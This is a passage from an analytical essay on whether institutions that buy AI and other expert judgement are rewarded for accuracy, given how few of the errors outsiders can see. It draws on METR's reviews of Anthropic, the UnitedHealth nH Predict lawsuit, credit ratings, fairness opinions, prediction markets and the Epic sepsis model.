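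Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) later went further, announcing that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic gave up its veto, though it can still demand the removal of certain kinds of information, and METR may say whether it thinks a removal was justified. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping its competitors. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, said that the company's July models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. Readers learned of this awkward conclusion but could not check much of the evidence behind it.

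SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) argued before these changes that METR was too small and too close to the company. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges's more serious objection is that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. The published criticism shows that METR can find and report faults, but real oversight also requires the power to make Anthropic change a decision, which METR does not have.

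Other companies are about to make similar arrangements. The White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The commitment is voluntary, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose auditors before they know the standards. They will also be selecting their own auditors, as the Gujarat plants that kept the old system did.

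Assigning auditors at random would be difficult while so few people are qualified to evaluate the most advanced models. The companies could more easily pay into a common fund, and a second team could repeat a random sample of each auditor's tests. Even without these changes, outsiders will be able to see whether a company replaces its auditor after a harsh report, and whether it ever delays a model because of such a report.

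## What this means for the incentive to be accurate

A harsh audit gives an AI company a reason to improve its systems only if the company loses something when people read it. The same goes for the hospitals, courts and agencies that buy AI. If they want a system partly so that others will accept their decisions, they need it to look accurate, and how accurate it has to be to look that way depends on who can see its mistakes.

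### What visible errors are worth

A small model makes this more precise, though its numbers are made up for illustration. A buyer gains *B* directly from each unit of accuracy, as a lender does when it makes fewer bad loans. The buyer also gains *K* from each unit of acceptance, which here includes both legitimation and cover. Acceptance follows accuracy only to the extent that outsiders can see errors. Call that extent *m*, which is 0 if they see no errors and 1 if they see them all. One more unit of accuracy is then worth

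*B* + *Km*.

If *B* is 1 and *K* is 5, more accuracy is worth 1 to an institution seeking acceptance when errors are hidden, and 3.5 when half are visible. It is worth 1 in both cases to a buyer who doesn't care about acceptance. Institutions seeking acceptance may therefore care more than other buyers whether AI is right, provided that other people can check. The comparison with divination doesn't show that they are indifferent to accuracy.

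However, the buyer can get acceptance in other ways. Suppose a reassuring interface or a publicity campaign raises acceptance by one unit, for the same price as a unit of accuracy. Either is worth 5. Accuracy is the better purchase only if 1 + 5*m* is more than 5, which requires outsiders to see over 80 per cent of the errors.

Buyers also have some control over *m*. Suppose a system is right 70 per cent of the time, while outsiders assume 90. If half of its errors come to light, outsiders might lower their estimate to 80 per cent. Counting ten percentage points as a unit, the buyer then loses one unit of acceptance, worth 5. The buyer would pay more to prevent that loss than to make the system ten points more accurate. A buyer whose system was better than people assumed would want to publish the system's results.

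In principle, this should expose the bad systems, because people could treat a failure to publish as a sign of bad results. But they can do so only if they know there is something to publish. A New York job applicant who found no bias audit for an employer's hiring software could not tell whether the employer was hiding a bad audit or did not use such software.

### Why errors stay hidden

Some errors are invisible even if nobody conceals them. In Albright's model of bail, for example, a release that goes wrong is visible but a needless detention is not, so *m* differs between the two kinds of error. Suppose a court detains 100 more defendants, 5 of whom would have committed a crime if released. It prevents 5 visible errors and makes 95 invisible ones. The court will look more accurate even though it makes 90 more errors overall.

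Occasionally an outside event reveals the hidden kind of error. New York had kept a man named Johnnie Baxstrom in a hospital for the criminally insane after his prison sentence ended. In 1966 the US Supreme Court ruled in his favour, and the state had to move nearly 1,000 patients like him to ordinary psychiatric hospitals, although psychiatrists had considered them too dangerous. The ruling allowed the sociologists Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza to study how these patients behaved outside secure hospitals, for *Careers of the Criminally Insane* (1974). Over four years, about one in five assaulted somebody, and about 3 per cent had to return to a secure hospital. Many were middle-aged by then and still under hospital care, so the psychiatrists may have been right about them when they were younger.

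A bail formula can make this problem worse. A court that updates its formula using recent cases has outcomes only for the people its judges released. If the formula is too harsh on some group, judges may detain more of that group, leaving less evidence of the error for the next update. Angelova and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing strict judges with lenient ones, but few courts have the data or the economists to do the same.

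People may mind only one of two kinds of error, even when both are easy to see. Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that when the Weather Channel gave a 20 per cent chance of rain, it rained only about 5 per cent of the time. People blame the forecaster when they get wet without an umbrella, but hardly anyone minds an unexpectedly dry afternoon. The Weather Channel's wish for acceptance made its forecasts less accurate, even though anyone could check them against the weather.

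When outsiders see few errors of either kind, their confidence in a method depends mostly on how plausible it seems and which of its successes they hear about, as was true of diviners' clients.

### Few people appeal

Wrongful refusals, unlike wrongful detentions, can come to light if the person refused appeals. Medicare Advantage is a privately run alternative to Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. Its insurers often require prior authorisation, so they must approve a treatment before it begins. In 2024 they received nearly 53 million requests and denied 4.1 million, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* by KFF, a health-policy research group. KFF also found that only 11.5 per cent of the denials led to an appeal, but that 80.7 per cent of those appeals partly or fully succeeded.

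That makes about 380,000 reversals, or 9 per cent of all denials. Nobody knows how many of the 3.6 million unappealed denials were wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among unappealed denials should be well below 80 per cent. If it were only 20 per cent, there would be about 725,000 further mistakes, nearly twice as many as the appeals uncovered. Not every reversal proves that the first decision was careless, because a doctor may send missing records with the appeal.

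Like the benefits agency that saved money by missing its own errors, an insurer may gain from a wrongful refusal, which makes *B* negative for this kind of error in the model. If *B* is −1 and *K* is still 5, the insurer gains from making fewer wrongful refusals only if outsiders can see more than a fifth of them. An appeal rate of 11.5 per cent would not be enough, but it might be with a larger *K*, so this example shows only how a low appeal rate could matter.

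### The lawsuit over nH Predict

In November 2023, patients and families sued UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, accusing it of exploiting the fact that few people appeal denials. The case concerns nH Predict, a program made by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with about six million earlier ones. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. According to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, the insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

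The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth let the program overrule patients' doctors and disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the program's estimates. It also alleges that the company knew the program had a 90 per cent error rate and kept using it because only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders would appeal. The plaintiffs say that patients who won an appeal soon received another denial.

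Both percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. The "error rate" is the alleged share of denials reversed on appeal, not the share of the program's estimates that were wrong. The plaintiffs state it "upon information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that they believe it but have not yet proved it. The 0.2 per cent comes from a study of a different market, Affordable Care Act plans, whose buyers are typically under 65. The appeal rate for Medicare Advantage as a whole is more than fifty times higher, though still low.

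UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), by contrast, describes nH Predict as a planning aid that helps staff prepare for a patient's discharge, for example by ordering equipment for her home. The company says that nurses and therapists who work as care coordinators can approve care, but only naviHealth's doctors can deny it. These doctors, it says, judge each case by Medicare's criteria without relying on the program.

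Even if all of this is true, the program could still have some influence. Coordinators use its estimates to help decide when to review a patient's stay, and at a review they may refer the case to a doctor who can end the cover. If an estimate is too short, the review may come too early. The doctor could then apply the criteria honestly and still end cover for some stays that nobody would otherwise have questioned that week. No public evidence yet shows how often this happened, if it did.

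No court has decided who is right. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim assumed the allegations were true, as judges must when a defendant asks them to dismiss a case. He dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining two, breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, depend on whether the company kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the plaintiffs could win even if nH Predict is accurate.

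In March, the court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs documents about how nH Predict works and what the company's internal AI Review Board had said about it, though not the source code or the data. The order also cites a Senate investigation which found that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures as well as the program, so the increase doesn't isolate the program's effect.

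The plaintiffs seek damages on the theory that members would have paid less for their insurance had they known about nH Predict (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). In the model's terms, they claim that acceptance depended on people not seeing how the company made decisions. UnitedHealth wants to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with a regulator. On 1 September, the magistrate judge allowed it to add that defence and told the parties to propose new deadlines (*Minute Entry*, 2026). *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) had earlier set 31 December 2026 for the plaintiffs' request to represent all affected members, and about 6 December 2027 for the case to be ready for trial. Either date may have changed since.

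### Credit ratings that regulation requires

It will be years before anyone knows how the market for AI advice rewards accuracy, so older markets for expert judgement are a useful test of the model. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors use ratings for information, but regulators have also built them into their rules, for example by letting banks hold less capital against highly rated bonds. A top rating then makes a bond worth more to a bank even if the bank learns nothing from the rating.

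Christian Opp, Marcus Opp and Milton Harris worked out the consequences in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (2013). The following example simplifies their argument and uses invented numbers. An agency can rate 100 bonds, half of which are safe, and checking each bond costs it 1. If it checks them all, investors can rely on a top rating, and each of the 50 safe borrowers will pay 4 for one. The agency takes in 200, spends 100 and keeps 100. If it gives every bond a top rating without checking, investors learn nothing and no borrower will pay.

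Now suppose the rules make a top rating worth an extra *y* to any borrower. The careful agency earns 100 + 50*y*. The careless one can sell twice as many top ratings and earns 100*y*, which is more if *y* is above 2. In the full model, a small regulatory advantage can make ratings either more or less informative, but a large enough one leads the agency to stop gathering information.

In this model, investors know that the inflated ratings are worthless as information, but pay for them because of what the rules allow. Making the errors visible therefore doesn't help. The first model assumed that people who see errors will withdraw their acceptance, but they may not if a rule requires or pays them to continue.

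There is good evidence that the rules add value to a rating. In *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (2010), Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan studied a Canadian agency whose ratings began to count under US regulations in 2003. The agency was already publishing its ratings, so the change gave investors no new information. Even so, firms it rated higher than other agencies did could then borrow at interest rates about 0.39 percentage points lower for each notch of difference.

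It is harder to show that this made agencies careless. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. The regulatory advantage may have contributed, but so did the agencies' dependence on fees from the issuers, and their models had never been tested by a nationwide fall in house prices. Many investors who risked their own money also overestimated the safety of these securities.

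For AI, the risk is greatest where a law requires an institution to have a score or a certificate but not to show that it is any good. A vendor can then sell the cheapest product that meets the requirement, and a buyer who knows it is poor has no reason to complain.

### Letters that say a merger is fair

When one company agrees to buy another, the directors often pay an investment bank for a fairness opinion, a letter stating that the price is fair from a financial point of view. US boards gained a strong reason to want such letters in 1985, when the Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors of Trans Union had been grossly negligent in approving its sale after a two-hour meeting, without a proper valuation. The court said the law did not require a banker's opinion, but directors could see how useful one would have been.

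Errors in such a letter are nearly impossible to catch. The bank typically compares the price with a wide range of possible values, and once the deal is done, nobody can observe what the company would have been worth on its own. The bank may also receive much of its fee only if the merger goes through. With a large *K* and an *m* close to zero, the model predicts that boards will buy many opinions but seldom demand good ones.

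*Are Fairness Opinions Fair?* (2009), by Darren Kisgen, Jun Qian and Weihong Song, examined a sample of mergers in which 80 per cent of the companies being sold had obtained a fairness opinion. These opinions made no detectable difference to the outcome of the deal, as one would expect if the boards mainly wanted legal protection. The 37 per cent of buyers that had an opinion paid a smaller premium over the target's market price than other buyers, which suggests that getting one helped them bargain or avoid overpaying. Yet their own shares did 2.3 per cent worse when the deal became public.

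Investors may have read the letter as a sign that the board was nervous. Or boards may have sought letters for deals that were already doubtful, in which case the letter did no damage. Either way, shareholders did not accept a merger simply because a bank had approved it. The letter seems to have done more to satisfy judges that directors took care than to convince investors that the deal would make money.

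Matthew Cain and David Denis found in *Information Production by Investment Banks* (2013) that the valuations behind fairness opinions gave the market new information. A bank that sells many other services has a reputation to protect, and disclosure rules expose its calculations to criticism. So the model is about right on the demand for fairness opinions but underestimates their quality.

### Accurate forecasts that few companies wanted

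Company prediction markets pose the opposite puzzle, because they produced good forecasts that managers were not eager to buy. Employees trade contracts that pay out if, say, a product launches by June. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 70 cents, the price implies a chance of about 70 per cent. Employees who think the price is wrong can profit by trading until it moves, so the price reflects what many people know.

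In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz examined markets at Google, Ford and an anonymous materials company. These had few traders and small rewards, and some participants had a stake in the outcome. Google's market was also too optimistic about Google. Even so, the markets improved on the forecasts of the companies' own experts, reducing the average squared error by as much as 25 per cent. Such markets have remained rare, which suggests that accuracy is not what managers chiefly want from forecasts.

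The economist Robin Hanson, who did much to develop prediction markets, blames office politics for companies' reluctance to use them. A manager whose project runs late can usually deflect blame by saying that nobody saw the delay coming. The manager loses that excuse if a market had put the chance of finishing on time at 30 per cent for months, because everybody can see that the delay was expected.

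This is plausible, but a market that predicted a delay would also make a manager who finished on time look brilliant. Hanson's explanation works best if managers fear blame more than they want credit, as the German officials who admitted to defensive decisions seem to have done. There are also several more mundane explanations. Somebody has to write precise questions and settle disputes about the answers, and employees have to spend time trading. A public price can reveal a secret to everyone in the company. Gambling and securities laws discourage the use of real money. And a somewhat better sales forecast may not be worth much if the factory would make the same number of cars anyway.

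Which markets survive should depend on which explanation is right. If Hanson is right, managers will tolerate markets on things they are not responsible for, such as a competitor's launch date or the price of steel, but will resist markets on their own deadlines. If cost is the problem, they should avoid both. AI could soon provide a clearer test. A language model can, at almost no cost and without traders, estimate the chance that a project will be late and show the estimate to just one person. If companies gladly use such estimates in private but will not record them where the board can later look them up, the cost of running a market was probably not the main obstacle.

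### Where accuracy pays anyway

Companies still spend enormous sums on making AI more accurate, and competition explains much of that spending. A programmer finds out within minutes whether the code an AI system wrote will run, and can switch to another system the same afternoon. For such a product, *B* is large and *m* is close to 1, so it makes little difference whether the buyer wants truth or approval. Public benchmarks, standard tests that anybody can use to compare systems, have the same effect for buyers who can't judge the product themselves.

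A good score on a benchmark doesn't guarantee good results in a particular hospital. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). The program gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it 63 per cent of the time, compared with 76 to 83 per cent in Epic's figures. It missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18 per cent of all admitted patients. Epic disputed the study but revised the program the following year.

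The hospitals had strong reasons to want a program that worked, and they were not obviously using this one for show. But they couldn't easily see its errors, because a doctor who treats sepsis that the program missed has no particular reason to report the miss. Once outsiders measured the errors, the product changed quickly, as the model predicts when *m* rises.

Liability is another source of pressure to be accurate, but it depends on the injured person learning that an AI system was involved and finding a lawyer. Even then, a confidential settlement may hide the error from everyone else. Courts also consider whether the defendant behaved reasonably, so a hospital can reduce its liability by documenting its procedures as well as by being right.

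Wanting acceptance is not a reliable incentive to be accurate, because acceptance can survive a visible failure. England dropped its exam algorithm four days after pupils saw their grades. But Robodebt continued for about three years after the public turned against it, and the credit-rating agencies survived the financial crisis. In 2015, Standard & Poor's agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle claims over its earlier ratings, yet it still dominates the business together with Moody's and Fitch. Pupils and their parents could put enough pressure on a government to change its mind within a week, but welfare claimants had less influence, and bond investors still needed ratings.

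Fear of scandal also gives agencies an uneven incentive to be accurate. An agency that makes as many mistakes as the exam algorithm did, but one letter at a time over several years, runs much less risk of scandal. It has most reason to avoid errors that make the news, which may be quite different from the errors it makes most often.

### Making errors visible

Publishing error rates is the most direct way to raise *m*, but institutions tend to publish what is easy to count. A 2024 federal rule now requires American health insurers to report their prior-authorisation decisions every year, and the first figures appeared in March. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* draws on data from 14 insurers. The American Academy of Pain Medicine's *Seniors Act and Medicare Advantage Prior Authorization* reports that these insurers denied 12 per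 cent of standard requests in Medicare Advantage, ranging from 5 per cent at Elevance to 17 per cent at UnitedHealth.

Denial rates don't show whether UnitedHealth makes more mistakes than other insurers, though a patient choosing a plan might read them that way. An insurer that requires approval only when a treatment looks doubtful will deny a larger share of requests than one that requires it for everything. *Where prior authorization stands*, from Becker's Payer Issues, notes that insurers also combine all services in their figures, so the data don't show which ones they refused. It adds that 67 per cent of appealed Medicare Advantage denials did not stand. This is closer to an error rate, but it covers only the people who appealed.

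Random audits fill that gap. Independent doctors could review a random sample of 400 denials that nobody appealed. If they judged 20 per cent to be wrong, the true share would probably lie between about 16 and 24 per cent, whether the insurer had issued ten thousand denials or three million. The reviewers would need to be as independent as the auditors in the Gujarat experiment, whom the plants could neither choose nor pay. They should also check some approvals, or the insurer could improve its score by approving everything.

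Reviewing files would not reveal needless detentions. A court could release a small random sample of the people who only just qualify for detention, to estimate how many of that group it detains needlessly. Some lenders similarly approve a few applicants their formula would reject, to test whether the formula is right. A court would find this harder to defend, because someone it released might hurt somebody. Detaining the whole group also harms people, but nobody can measure that harm until the court releases some of the group.

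Easier appeals would reveal and correct more errors. An agency could print a short appeal form on the refusal letter, keep paying the benefit until it has decided the appeal, or automatically send every refusal above a certain value to a second reviewer. These measures cost money, and some people would appeal without good grounds. Appeals also miss benefits granted in error, since nobody appeals against a benefit she should not have received. An agency judged only by its reversals would therefore have a reason to become too generous.

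The institution can record each prediction before the outcome is known and score it afterwards. A common method is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Suppose a project really has a 70 per cent chance of finishing on time. A forecaster who says 70 per cent can expect a score of 0.21, while one who says 90 or 50 per cent can expect 0.25. She does best by stating what she believes. A Brier score would have penalised the Weather Channel for overstating the chance of rain, which its viewers forgave.

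Someone other than the forecaster has to keep the record, because people who choose which predictions to remember can make almost any method look good. The scores must also reach somebody who can act on them. A hospital board that sees a system's score fall can renegotiate or cancel the contract, but a patient who reads the same score on the hospital's website can do little about it.
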